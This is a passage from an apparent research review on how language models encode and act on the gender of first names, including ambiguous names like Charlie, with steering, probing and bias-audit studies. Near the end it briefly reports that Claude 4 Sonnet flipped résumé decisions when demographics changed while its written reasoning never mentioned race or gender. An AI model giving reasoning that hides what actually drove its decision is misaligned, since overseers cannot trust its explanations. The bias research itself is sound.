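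These positions correlated with s at 0.85 to 0.98. The correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.98, far above the 0.60 that An and colleagues found between score and answer in the same model, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cyberey and colleagues derived their line from the model's answers, chose the layer (the stage of the model's calculation) where it worked best, and tested it on more sentences of the same type. An and colleagues derived theirs from nine word pairs and tested it on names.

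The 2025 study also has evidence that the line affects what the model does. When the researchers subtracted each sentence's position on the line from its vector, the typical size of s in Mistral-Nemo-12B fell from 0.65 to 0.02. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 0.65 to 0.32, so a good part of that model's gender information must be outside the line, even though the correlation was 0.98.

Cyberey and colleagues also tested 100 feminine, 100 masculine and 100 gender-neutral names in a question about the person's job. They report that feminine names had positive positions and masculine names negative ones, while gender-neutral names tended to be closest to zero. This is better evidence of a real middle than any of the correlations, because it is based on how far names are from a neutral point, and a mixture of strongly feminine and strongly masculine names would not produce it.

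However, the result comes from Qwen-1.8B, a very small chat model. It was the only model in which the values of s formed a single hump. In most of the others, the values clustered near −1, 0 and 1, as if the model were sorting sentences into female, male and neither. These values were measured on sentences rather than names, but a model that behaves like this may well have three categories where the scale suggests a smooth transition.

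Neutral points don't transfer reliably between tasks, either. When the researchers switched to a pronoun-filling task, most sentences fell on the feminine side of zero, including many for which Qwen-1.8B favored male pronouns. They had to recalculate the neutral point from a third of the new sentences.

### Moving a model along the line

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use the same kind of line without names. They remove the stated gender from a text, such as a loan applicant's profile, shift the model's vector to the neutral point, and push it toward the masculine or the feminine end in steps of 0.2 from −1 to 1. They record the model's decision at each of the eleven positions. The slope of a straight line fitted to the results measures how much the decision depends on gender.

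For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender in the profile altered the predicted rate of bad credit by less than one percentage point. Moving along the line gave a sensitivity of about 5 percent, with more predictions of bad credit toward the masculine end. The method avoids the shortage of ambiguous names because a researcher can choose any position on the line. But the position halfway to the feminine end is a constructed vector, and possibly no real name produces a similar one. The slope also assumes a linear relationship, although eleven positions are enough to check for a curve. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a single dimension "grossly oversimplifies" gender.

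### Classifiers trained on the vectors

Another approach is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict gender directly from a model's vectors instead of looking for a scale. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, added an instruction such as "Sign off as Mary" to requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, using the ten most common names for each sex in the 1990 US census. Their probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the name's gender with at most 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same technique distinguished a writing style more common among women from one more common among men with 98.8 percent accuracy.

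The figure for names is low partly because the researchers averaged the vectors of all the words in the request. A single name was only a small part of that average, while a writing style affects many words at once. They also found that the name had almost no effect on the complexity or style of the replies. A probe can therefore detect a name's gender even when that gender makes no noticeable difference to the output.

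Probes can also be nonlinear. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained small neural networks on models' vectors to predict whether a model would pick a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown", and most of the networks were accurate. These probes locate biased answers rather than measure the femininity of names, but a similar network could test whether representing a name's gender also takes more than one dimension.

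A model's reading of a name could also be compared with people's ratings of how feminine the name seems, instead of the share of people given that name who are female. That share reflects parents' choices, and people need not perceive a name in proportion to it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) collected people's ratings of the gender they associate with physical descriptions, and found that 16 recent models only partly reproduced the human pattern. Similar ratings for first names would test a graded scale better than two labels, since they could show directly whether people and models place Charlie in the middle.

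### Names that no model has seen

Language models associate gender even with names that don't exist, so birth records can't fully explain these associations. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked two chatbots to complete sentences such as "Although Pelcra was sick..." and counted how often the continuation used "she", "her" or "hers". The invented names ended in either a vowel (Pelcra) or a consonant (Pelcrad). They ran each item 1,000 times.

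| Model | Name ends in a vowel | Name ends in a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 71% | 25% |
| Vicuna-13B | 40% | 2% |

Among English speakers, women's names end in vowels more often than men's names, and people use this cue to guess the gender of an unfamiliar name. Cai and colleagues describe the effect in chatbots as an association between sound and gender, but the chatbots received only text, so they must have learned it from spelling. The researchers took their design from a published experiment on people, which the models could have seen in training. The effect remained when the researchers left out the example names from that publication.

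Both chatbots are from early 2023, and the size of the effect may be different in current models. The experiment also measured pronouns in the output rather than positions on a gender direction. Still, it suggests why a name's score might differ from the share of people with that name who are female. Training data contains plenty of text about people called Olivia, but for a rare name the spelling may be almost the only evidence. A rare boys' name that ends in "a" could then get a feminine score even if no girl has ever had it.

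## What do models do with a name that fits both women and men?

When a name like Charlie has a femininity score near the middle of the scale, a model might pick a gender, avoid one, or answer that the name gives too little information. The score alone doesn't determine which, and the output varies a great deal between models and with the wording of the question.

### Asking models to recognize neutral names

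Zhiwen You and colleagues tested five language models from 2023 and early 2024. They used birth records from the United States, the Canadian province of Alberta and France to label each name female, male or neutral for a given year, then sampled equal numbers of each. They gave the models one name at a time and asked for one of the three labels. For comparison, they trained BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, on labeled examples from the same records. The table shows the percentage of American names that each model labeled correctly.

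| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names | Neutral names, with birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 | 7.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| BERT (trained for the task) | 84.5 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 gave a gender to most of the neutral names. They did even worse on French names, where GPT-3.5 recognized 9 percent of the neutral ones and Llama 3 recognized 7 percent. Llama 2 scored 99.7 percent on neutral names only because it called almost every name neutral. Its overall accuracy was 36 percent, and always answering "neutral" would have scored 33 percent.

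These scores probably understate how well the models did, because You and colleagues used overlapping definitions of "neutral" (at least 10 percent of each sex) and "female" (at least 85 percent girls). A name that is 87 percent female fits both, and they don't explain which label they gave it. If they labeled it "neutral," a model that answered "female" was marked wrong for a sensible answer.

Names below 85 percent raise a similar problem. The researchers told the models that a neutral name is "not predominantly associated with any single gender," but few people would describe Avery, which is 79 percent female, that way. A model that followed this instruction would answer "female" for Avery and be marked wrong. The paper doesn't break down the neutral names by how evenly they split, so it's unclear how many errors are of this kind.

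BERT could learn where the cut-off was from 78,480 American examples, while the other models had only the instruction. The same name can also appear in the data under several years, so BERT had probably seen many of the test names during training. Its score of 90.6 percent shows that a model can learn this labeling rule, but not that it understands ambiguous names.

Adding the birth year helped BERT slightly, but Claude 3 Haiku's score on neutral names fell from 30 to 7 percent, even though the labels depend on the year. The effect was just as bad for names whose label had changed over the decades, where the year matters most. GPT-3.5 recognized 32 percent of the neutral cases among these names without the year and 4 percent with it. Mixtral was the exception and held steady. You et al. suggest this is because it had more numerical training data, but they didn't test that.

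The prompt also affected the scores. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to act as a gender prediction tool, its score on a set of French neutral names fell from 17 to 10 percent. On the American names with changing labels, adding five labeled examples raised GPT-3.5's score from 32 to 44 percent but lowered Mixtral's from 32 to 17 percent. Because scores vary this much between prompts, it is risky to treat any single figure as a model's ability to recognize ambiguous names.

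### When models answer "Unknown"

Newer models can be much less likely to guess a gender. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested two models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 10,000 Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. They deliberately included many ambiguous names and took each name's gender split from records of about 30 million company shareholders. They described each person as an academic author and asked for "Male," "Female" or "Unknown." Haiku answered "Unknown" for 92 percent of the names and Gemini for 72 percent.

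Haiku doesn't always decline to label people by gender. When the same researchers tested it on the full names of 300 authors cited in political science journals, most of them Western, it gave a gender for 96 percent.

"Unknown" is a good answer for an ambiguous name, but the models were only slightly more likely to give it for ambiguous names than for others. Haiku assigned a gender to 5 percent of the names that were at most 60 percent one sex and 12 percent of those that were more than 80 percent one sex. Gemini did so for 19 and 37 percent. Nearly half of the names that Haiku called "Unknown" were more than 80 percent one sex, about the same proportion as in the whole sample. So the answer reveals almost nothing about whether a Chinese name is ambiguous, and mostly reflects how little the model can infer, or will output, about the name.

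A trial with 200 names shows how much the results depend on the question. An answer counted as correct if it matched the name's majority gender.

| Wording | Haiku: names labeled | Haiku: correct, if labeled | Gemini: names labeled | Gemini: correct, if labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely gender of an author | 8% | 94% | 26% | 94% |
| Same, framed as research on Chinese publishing | 67% | 75% | 62% | 86% |
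| Which gender the name is more common for | 100% | 55% | 81% | 81% |
| Likely gender, with five labeled examples | 49% | 77% | 43% | 92% |

Under the first wording, Gemini labeled about 24 percent of all 200 names correctly (it labeled 26 percent, and 94 percent of those labels were correct). Under the third, it labeled about 66 percent correctly. Gemini must therefore have had usable information about many of the names for which it had answered "Unknown." Haiku's results are less clear. It labeled every name under the third wording but did barely better than chance, although it had done clearly better than chance under the second.

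The first wording is also about a person, while the third is about a name. Somebody could reasonably know that a name is mostly female and still decline to guess the gender of one author who has it, so a model that answers "Unknown" to the first question and "female" to the third isn't contradicting itself.

Offering "Unknown" as an answer may also make models more likely to choose it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to true/false questions led models to choose it even for questions they could otherwise answer. The right answer was often still present in the model's written reasoning or in its intermediate vectors. Those questions had definite answers, whereas a name like Charlie doesn't settle a person's gender, but the same effect could easily inflate the number of names that a model seems unable to classify.

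### Fifty percent, a guess and "cannot tell"

A model can respond to an ambiguous name with a calibrated probability of 50 percent for each gender, an unstable guess, or a statement that it cannot determine the gender. Tests often fail to distinguish these three responses.

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match real frequencies. If it gives a group of names a P(female) of 0.5, about half of the people with those names should be women. For Charlie, 0.5 is almost exactly right. But a model might also give 0.5 to a Chinese name that it has hardly ever seen and that is 95 percent female. A set of such names, half of them mostly female and half mostly male, would pass a calibration test even if the model had learned nothing about any of them. A model can give 0.5 because a name is mixed or because the name is unfamiliar, and we can't tell which from P(female) alone.

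An average near the middle is weaker evidence still, since it can hide a mix of strongly feminine and strongly masculine names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) plots name vectors from a Google model in two dimensions. The 25 gender-neutral names, all between 25 and 75 percent female, are scattered across the plot, while the female and male names form separate groups. That fits such a mix at least as well as it fits a distinct middle group. (Two dimensions leave out most of what is in the vectors, so the plot can't settle the matter.)

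A model can give the same answer every time even when it is almost evenly split between "female" and "male." Suppose P(female) is 0.51 for a name. If researchers set the model to always give its most probable answer, as they often do, it will answer "female" a thousand times out of a thousand. If a small change in wording lowers the probability to 0.49, all thousand answers become "male." Researchers can detect this instability by rewording the prompt or reading the probabilities directly, but not by repeating the same prompt.

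A model can answer "unknown" only if the test format allows it, and a format that records only P(female) doesn't. The "neutral" label that You and colleagues offered describes the name rather than what anyone can infer about a person. A test that offered both "neutral" and "unknown," used several wordings and recorded probabilities would separate most of these cases.

### How an occupation changes the answer

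Most text about a person contains more than a name. An and colleagues tested how a model's answer changes when the prompt also mentions a job. They told the model that a person with one of their 470 names was, for example, a nurse, asked whether the person was male or female, and compared P(female) with its value for the name alone. They used 28 occupations, with the word "person" as a control because any extra sentence might change the answer a little. They also compared the name's femininity score before and after they mentioned the job.

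In all four models, jobs held mostly by women raised both numbers, and jobs held mostly by men lowered them. In three of the models, strongly gendered names mostly kept their original P(female) whatever the job, while ambiguous names moved more. In the fourth, OLMo-7B, the answers for strongly gendered names also changed with the job.

It is tempting to conclude that stereotypes about jobs affect people with ambiguous names the most. But some of this pattern would appear in a model with no bias at all, as Bayes' rule shows. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of "woman" divided by the probability of "man":

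odds after = odds before × P(job | woman) ÷ P(job | man)

In the biographies that An and colleagues used, 90.9 percent of the nurses are women. If there are equal numbers of women and men overall, a woman is ten times as likely as a man to be a nurse (90.9 ÷ 9.1). For a name that is 50 percent female, learning that the person is a nurse raises the odds that the person is a woman from 1:1 to 10:1, and the probability by 41 percentage points, to 0.91. For a name that is 98 percent female, the same evidence raises the odds from 49:1 to 490:1, but the probability by less than 2 percentage points, to 0.998.

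The next table adds a name that is 2 percent female, and a second job, comedian, for which the biographies are 21.1 percent female.

| Share female | After "nurse" | After "comedian" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 91% | 21% |
| 98% | 99.8% | 93% |

The ambiguous name shifts most in both columns. Good reasoning about probabilities would therefore produce a larger shift for Charlie than for Olivia, so that difference isn't by itself a sign of bias. Strongly gendered names should still shift somewhat. If 2 percent of people with a name are women, a nurse with that name has about a one-in-six chance of being a woman, so a model that kept its estimate at 2 percent would be giving the job too little weight.

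(The calculation assumes that, among women and among men, the name has no further connection with the job. This is only roughly true, because names also differ by age and class.)

Log-odds allow a fairer comparison, because the same evidence adds the same amount for every name. For "nurse" that amount is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The gap between a model's scores for "female" and "male" is already a log-odds, so researchers could check directly whether "nurse" widens it by about 2.3 for both Charlie and Olivia. If it did, the model would be using the job consistently and in proportion. If it widened the gap by 5 for Charlie, the model would be relying far too much on the stereotype. An and colleagues report changes in probability, which can't distinguish these cases. Their femininity scores have no ceiling at 1, so Bayes' rule wouldn't explain a larger shift in those scores for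 ambiguous names.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can treat people badly if it always gives the most likely answer. In this example, one in eleven nurses called Charlie would be a man, and such a model would call all of those men "she."

### People use "she" less than the names suggest

People don't follow the statistics exactly either. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024), in *Biased inferences about gender from names*, chose 21 first names that ranged from masculine to feminine. Fifty people had rated how feminine each name was, and their ratings correlated with American birth records at 0.92, with no consistent lean towards masculine or feminine. So people know roughly how often a name is given to girls and to boys.

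The researchers then asked 457 other people to complete short stories, such as one about a character called Jordan who walked the dog and made coffee, and counted the pronouns. When the character had only a surname, 82 percent of the completions used "he" and 8 percent used "she." With a first name, 49 percent used "he" and 44 percent used "she," although the names leaned very slightly feminine on average. "She" became more common than "he" only once a name was somewhat feminine, rather than at the midpoint of the scale. Some people still used "he" for Jackie, which leans feminine. For Chris, which leans masculine, people who didn't use "he" tended to avoid gendered pronouns rather than use "she."

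When people saw a first name, they leaned slightly toward "he," but this result depends partly on how the researchers counted completions without a gendered pronoun. They grouped these with "he," and when they checked whether this mattered, the overall shortage of "she" among characters with first names was no longer statistically significant. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of the lean. In it, 1,351 people recalled the gender of characters they had read about, and their answers leaned male even when the story had given a first name.

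Gardner and Brown-Schmidt also cite earlier studies in which about 75 percent of readers assumed a character with a gender-neutral name was male, a much larger effect than in their own pronoun counts. They found no sign that the lean toward "he" was stronger for androgynous names than for clearly gendered ones.

### Do models default to male?

Models learn from text that people wrote, so a similar lean would be unsurprising. The closest test for names is *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026). They collected 640 short texts by native English speakers and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite them as journalism or as comedy. One text asks for the new address of somebody called Leslie and uses no pronouns. When the original didn't indicate a gender, the models often added one, and for ambiguous words they added "he" more often than "she."

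However, only 30 of the texts combine an ambiguous name with no pronouns, and the result pools names with ambiguous job titles such as "healthcare worker." Kotek and colleagues also don't compare the pronouns with the share of each name's bearers who are female. Some supposedly neutral names, such as Jordan, are more common among men, so "he" is the better guess for them. A tendency toward "he" is a male default only if it is stronger than the names would predict.

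The lean toward the masculine is much clearer in texts without names. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examines 23,800 stories about animals by leading language models. The models often avoided gender by writing "the dog" or "it," but they made 40.6 percent of the characters masculine and only 2.2 percent feminine, so 95 percent of the gendered characters were masculine. Translating from English into a language with more gendered grammar can require choosing a gender that the original left open. *ConGA* (2026) reports that both systems it tested mostly chose masculine forms.

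Models that avoid gender in ordinary descriptions may still default to male when forced to choose. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four small open models on pictures of workers whose faces were hidden or missing. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always wrote "the person." When made to guess "male" or "female," all four called at least 88 percent of the hairdressers male, although 92 percent of American hairdressers are women. For some jobs, such as babysitter, the models' internal vectors leaned female while the answer was "male." The test used pictures rather than names, and a figure's build could hint at a gender even without a face, but the result shows that a neutral description is poor evidence that a model has made no assumption.

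A model can also default to women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* covers OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The researchers gave the model a worker's job and education, asked for a short narrative about that person, and used a second model to identify the character's gender. OLMo 3 produced female characters more often than US employment figures would suggest, except in jobs with very few women. This tendency grew with each later stage of training. Compared with the original text predictor, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first of these stages and 3.1 times as high after the last. The data for that first stage contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, which the researchers consider too small a difference to explain the change.

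Bhetwal and colleagues likewise found that small open models leaned toward female names when filling in a blank. Whether a model defaults to male or female therefore seems to depend on the task, and possibly on how developers trained the model after its initial training on text, so "models assume men" is too broad a summary. Of the studies that found a male default, only the one on rewriting included ambiguous first names, so the others are weaker evidence that a model will assume Charlie is a man.

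A model could also avoid the choice by using "they" for one person. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, measured how probable this was in nine older models, using 40 names, half of them gender-neutral. Seven of the models gave sensible enough results to analyze. When asked for "correct" or "natural" language, these models rarely favored "they" and chose much as they did when asked to sound conservative. Asking for inclusive language, or for wording that wouldn't misgender anyone, made "they" more likely. So a model that writes "he" about Casey may well write "they" after one extra sentence of instructions, even though what it has learned about the name hasn't changed.

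## Does a name's place on the scale predict how a model treats its bearer?

A model could represent the names Olivia and Liam very differently and still treat people with those names the same. An and colleagues looked for a link between representation and treatment by having their four models guess people's occupations from short biographies. They then compared the guesses with the share of each name's bearers who are female and with the name's femininity score.

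### The same biographies with 470 names

The biographies, which had no names or gendered pronouns, come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset of real people's online biographies. Each occupation has 270 biographies, half about women and half about men. The researchers inserted each name in turn and took the occupation with the highest probability as the model's answer.

One biography describes a sports enthusiast who writes daily devotional books for fans. The person is a pastor, but Llama-3.1-8B's answer depended on the name.

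| Name | Share female | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Luis | 0.5% | pastor |
| Logan | 7.4% | pastor |
| Jerre | 43.7% | pastor |
| Alejandra | 99.0% | journalist |
| Khadijah | 99.9% | journalist |
| Margarete | 100% | journalist |

Luis and Alejandra are both Spanish names, so ethnicity is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But the text never mentions a church, and "journalist" is a reasonable guess about somebody who writes about sports, so the name probably decided between answers that were already close in probability. None of these names is between 44 and 99 percent female, so the example can't show where on the scale the answer changed or whether Jerre was close to that point.

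Removing names and pronouns doesn't remove every clue to gender. For example, the dietitian's biography from the first section mentions the writer's pregnancy. Every name appears in the same text, so such clues don't favor either end of the scale, but they may weaken the effect of the name.

### Two coefficients

To go beyond single examples, An and colleagues calculated a true positive rate for every name in every occupation:

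true positive rate = biographies given the right occupation ÷ 270

For each occupation, they then correlated this rate with the share of each name's bearers who are female, and called the result the bias coefficient. It is positive if a model recognizes the occupation more reliably under feminine names and negative if it does so under masculine ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the coefficient was −0.55 for pastors, whose biographies in the dataset are 24 percent female, and +0.68 for dietitians, whose biographies are 93 percent female. The female share of a name's bearers therefore accounts for 30 percent of the variation in the rate for pastors and 46 percent for dietitians.

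The coefficient measures how consistent a pattern is, not its size. If a model recognized 90 percent of dietitians with the most masculine names and 91 percent with the most feminine, with a steady rise in between, the coefficient would be close to 1 although the name hardly mattered. The slope in percentage points would show the size of the effect. With 470 names, even a coefficient of about 0.2 passes the strict significance test that An and colleagues used.

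A high true positive rate isn't necessarily favorable treatment. A model that answers "dietitian" more readily for women will correctly label more of the dietitians among them, but it will probably also mislabel more women in other jobs as dietitians.

The internal coefficient uses numbers from inside the model. It replaces share female with the name's femininity score, measured where the name last appears in the prompt and averaged over the 270 biographies, and replaces the true positive rate with the average probability of the right occupation. An and colleagues ranked the names by each number and correlated the ranks, so the coefficient measures how consistently one number rises or falls with the other, even if the relationship isn't linear.

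They then checked whether occupations with a high bias coefficient also had a high internal coefficient. The table shows this agreement, again as a rank correlation.

| Model | Agreement of the two coefficients |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.90 |

### Why the score is a weak bias detector

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the two coefficients share most of their inputs and really differ only in how they measure the name. The true positive rate is how often the model ranks the right occupation first, and the average probability is how much weight it gives that occupation. Both come from the same prompts.

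Even a noisy measure of the name can produce high agreement. If the score were share female plus random error, the error would weaken the link between score and occupation by about the same proportion in all 28 occupations. The occupations would therefore keep their order, and the two coefficients would agree almost perfectly. That may be how Phi reaches 0.90 with a score that is only loosely related to birth records (a correlation of 0.44). The estimates are also imprecise, because with 28 occupations, Llama's 0.61 could plausibly be anything from about 0.3 to 0.8.

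Disagreement about an occupation is more informative, since random error can't easily cause it. For nurses and journalists, the internal coefficient failed to show a bias that was present in the answers. For physicians and accountants, it indicated a bias that the answers didn't have. An auditor who relied on the coefficient would have missed the association of nursing with women, one of the stereotypes an auditor would most want to catch, and would have investigated physicians unnecessarily.

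One possible reason is that the score reflects more than gender. If a model associated physicians with Asian names, for example, and those names had low scores, the internal coefficient would show a masculine pattern for physicians that had nothing to do with gender. An and colleagues didn't test this, but they conclude that it remains difficult to detect bias reliably from internal representations.

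Calculating the internal coefficient also takes at least as much work as counting the model's mistakes, because it requires the same biographies and names, as well as the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

Research on other internal measures has had mixed results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes early work in which reducing bias in word vectors did little for fairness in later tasks, and newer studies that found anything from negligible to fairly strong links. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) also calls the evidence inconclusive and notes that the strongest negative results come from older systems with one fixed vector per word. The failures for nurses and physicians are therefore similar to some earlier findings, but they don't prove that every internal measure will fail.

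### What a graded scale adds

Share female is still useful without the score. If accuracy changes step by step as names become more feminine, the result is less likely to be an accident of which names were chosen, just as a drug's effect is more convincing when larger doses have larger effects. An and colleagues report that true positive rates often followed such a trend.

With a graded scale, researchers can also look for curved relationships, but a correlation is the wrong tool for that when most names are at the ends of the scale. Names farther from the average have more influence on a correlation, and ambiguous names are close to the average. The 52 names between 25 and 75 percent female make up 11 percent of An and colleagues' sample but contribute less than 1 percent of its spread (the sum of squared distances from the average).

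Suppose that a model's accuracy rises by 20 points from all-male to all-female names, with enough scatter for a correlation of 0.55. If the model also lost 10 points on every ambiguous name, the correlation in this sample would fall only to about 0.54, a change too small to notice. Comparing the average for the 52 ambiguous names with the straight-line trend would make the drop obvious, because the margin of error would be only 3 or 4 points. The data for this check already exist, although the uneven ethnic mix of the ambiguous names would complicate it.

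### Changing the gender direction to test cause

A correlation between score and answers doesn't show that a model uses the gender direction to reach its answers. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the model's vectors along that direction and checking whether the answers change.

Cyberey and colleagues found that a gender direction can correlate strongly with a model's answers even when removing it has little effect. They compared their own method of finding the direction with the usual one, which subtracts the average vector of masculine sentences from that of feminine ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, positions along the usual direction correlated with the model's answers at 0.84, but removing it only reduced the typical gap between the probabilities of female and male words from 0.65 to 0.60. In Ministral-8B, the correlation was 0.95, and removal reduced the gap from 0.50 to 0.05. Both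 correlations are higher than any that An and colleagues found between score and answer, so we can infer little from theirs about what removing the direction would do.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions by giving models real résumés for IT jobs, with the name and pronouns changed and instructions not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates were small with simple prompts. When they added a description of the company's culture or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring women over men and Black over White candidates. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

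In four open models they then moved every vector to a neutral midpoint:

new vector = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the original vector, u is a direction of length one, and b is the point halfway between the two groups' average positions on it. They did this for a gender direction and a race direction at once, in every layer and for every token. The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points in all cases and usually to less than 1. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the researchers hadn't fitted them to these résumés. (In early trials they set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, and the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers, which is another reason not to treat zero as neutral.)

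This is good evidence that information along these directions contributed to the gaps. Because the main test edited both directions together, it can't show how much the gender direction contributed alone. The edit probably also changed more than the gaps. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Treating everybody like the most favored group would raise the average by half of each gap, which is only 12 points even if the race and gender gaps were both as large as 12 points.

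In the worked example with invented vectors, Olivia scored 13.2, Charlie 8.0 and Liam 3.0. The formula would move each name to the midpoint between Olivia and Liam, 8.1, so Olivia and Liam would each shift by about 5 and Charlie by 0.1. If a model's treatment of a name depends on its position on the line, the edit should change results for Olivia and Liam and leave those for Charlie nearly as they were. Karvonen and Marks couldn't check this because they tested only two genders, but it would be a much better test of the scale than another correlation.

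### Inserting a gender, and what an edit leaves behind

Researchers can insert gender information instead of removing it. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had a version of OLMo-7B write descriptions of patients. It described 94 percent of multiple sclerosis patients as female, while about 76 percent of people with the disease in the United States are female. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and copied it into the middle of the model's processing of the disease's name. Copying the activity at normal strength didn't reverse the patients' gender, but at double strength or more, every patient was male.

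Activity recorded from the words "prostate cancer" had the same effect. It also worked in sentences about nurses and secretaries, where a stronger version changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases. Inserting a gender also affected the model's predictions of depression risk from hospital notes that didn't state the patient's gender. These experiments show that the model can use gender information, but they overstate its ordinary influence because they doubled the strength of the inserted activity.

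Removing a gender direction from a model usually leaves some gender information behind. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed one from a model that answers questions about pictures, the model still labeled 30 percent of the nurses female. A random change of the same size didn't shift the answers, so the effect of the removal was specific to gender.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three standard methods for switching the gender in Llama-2-7B's vectors. The methods made the model favor words of the new gender in 81 to 93 percent of cases. But classifiers could recover the original gender with 89 to 99 percent accuracy, up from 78 percent before the edits, probably because the edits moved the two groups in different ways and so left a trace of where each had started. The paper's own method lowered that accuracy to 63 percent and switched the preferred words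 in 99 percent of cases, but it also reduced accuracy in recovering the person's profession by 6.7 points. An edited model can therefore give more balanced answers while its vectors still contain plenty of gender information that a different prompt might bring out.

### Internal differences without visible ones

A model can represent groups differently inside even when its answers show no difference. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, sent career questions to three small open models and added a phrase such as "I'm a woman." They measured each prompt's position along an "expertise" direction computed from sentences by self-described experts and novices. Demographic groups differed more along this direction than in the reading level of the answers. Pushing Gemma-2-2B toward "expert" raised its rate of hiring recommendations from 50 to 75 percent, and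 pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 25 percent.

However, the paper is inconsistent about gender. The text lists gender among the attributes that changed the internal measure, but the main figure's caption reports no significant gender differences. The paper is therefore better evidence for the general point than for any claim about women and men.

Studies of other attributes disagree about how much such hidden differences matter. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined mortgage decisions that looked fair by race. Pushing the models' vectors toward one racial group changed the decisions, but pushing them the other way had little effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which covers age, political party, race and religion, found that part of a model's calculation can represent people's identities accurately even though changing that part alone is not enough to change the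 model's predictions correctly.

An internal difference is a good reason to test a model in more situations, but it doesn't establish discrimination by itself. Karvonen and Marks tested more situations by adding company descriptions. Reading the model's explanations can't replace such tests. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the candidate's demographic details changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

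### Judges and cited authors

Researchers have also studied whether people's outcomes change with their name's position on a scale. Coffey and McLaughlin (2009), in *Do Masculine Names Help Female Lawyers Become Judges?*, used the records of 2.2 million registered voters in South Carolina to calculate what percentage of people with each name were men. The names of the state's 52 female judges averaged 8.4 percent male, compared with 2.6 percent for female voters. Male judges' names were no more masculine than those of other men.

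The estimated effect is far from linear. Compared with a woman called Sue, a woman called Kelly (10 percent male) was about 5 percent more likely to be a judge, a woman called Cameron (76 percent male) about three times as likely, and a woman called Bruce (99 percent male) about five times as likely.

Those larger numbers come from only four judges with mostly male names: Bruce, Barney, Cameron and Dale. The average for the other 48 judges is 1.9 percent, below the average for female voters. That comparison is a little unfair, because the voters' average also includes some women with very masculine names. A test of medians, which four people can hardly affect, did find a difference (p = 0.02). There is therefore reasonable evidence of some difference, but the estimate for Bruce is close to anecdotal.

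The cause is also uncertain. Coffey and McLaughlin compared judges with all voters because the list of lawyers didn't record gender, so their result could simply mean that masculine names are more common among women who study law. Wealthier parents may also be more likely both to choose such names and to raise future judges. County incomes showed no sign of this, but they are a very rough measure of a family's wealth. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière report that a 2016 follow-up by Coffey and McLaughlin found an advantage in lawyers' earnings even after accounting for family wealth and reputation.

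Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière found a different curve in citations of papers published from 2010 to 2019 by authors at American institutions. They ordered names from most feminine to most masculine and, at each point, subtracted the cumulative share of papers from the cumulative share of citations. If names up to some point account for 60 percent of the papers and 57 percent of the citations, the result is −3 points. The curve falls where names receive fewer citations than their number of papers would suggest, and rises where they receive more.

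Overall, the most masculine names received more than their share, while feminine, neutral and moderately masculine names all received less. For single-author papers in the life sciences, the curve kept falling until names were about 83 percent male. The curve's highest and lowest values differed by roughly 5 to 9 points in the life sciences, depending on the author's role, and by about 3 points for most roles in the physical sciences.

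The researchers argue that earlier studies found little or no gap per paper because they combined moderately and extremely masculine names in one "male" group. That is probably only part of the reason, since most men have names at the extreme. The researchers list other possible causes of the pattern, including older authors' longer careers, men's habit of citing themselves more often, and readers' reactions to names that seem foreign.

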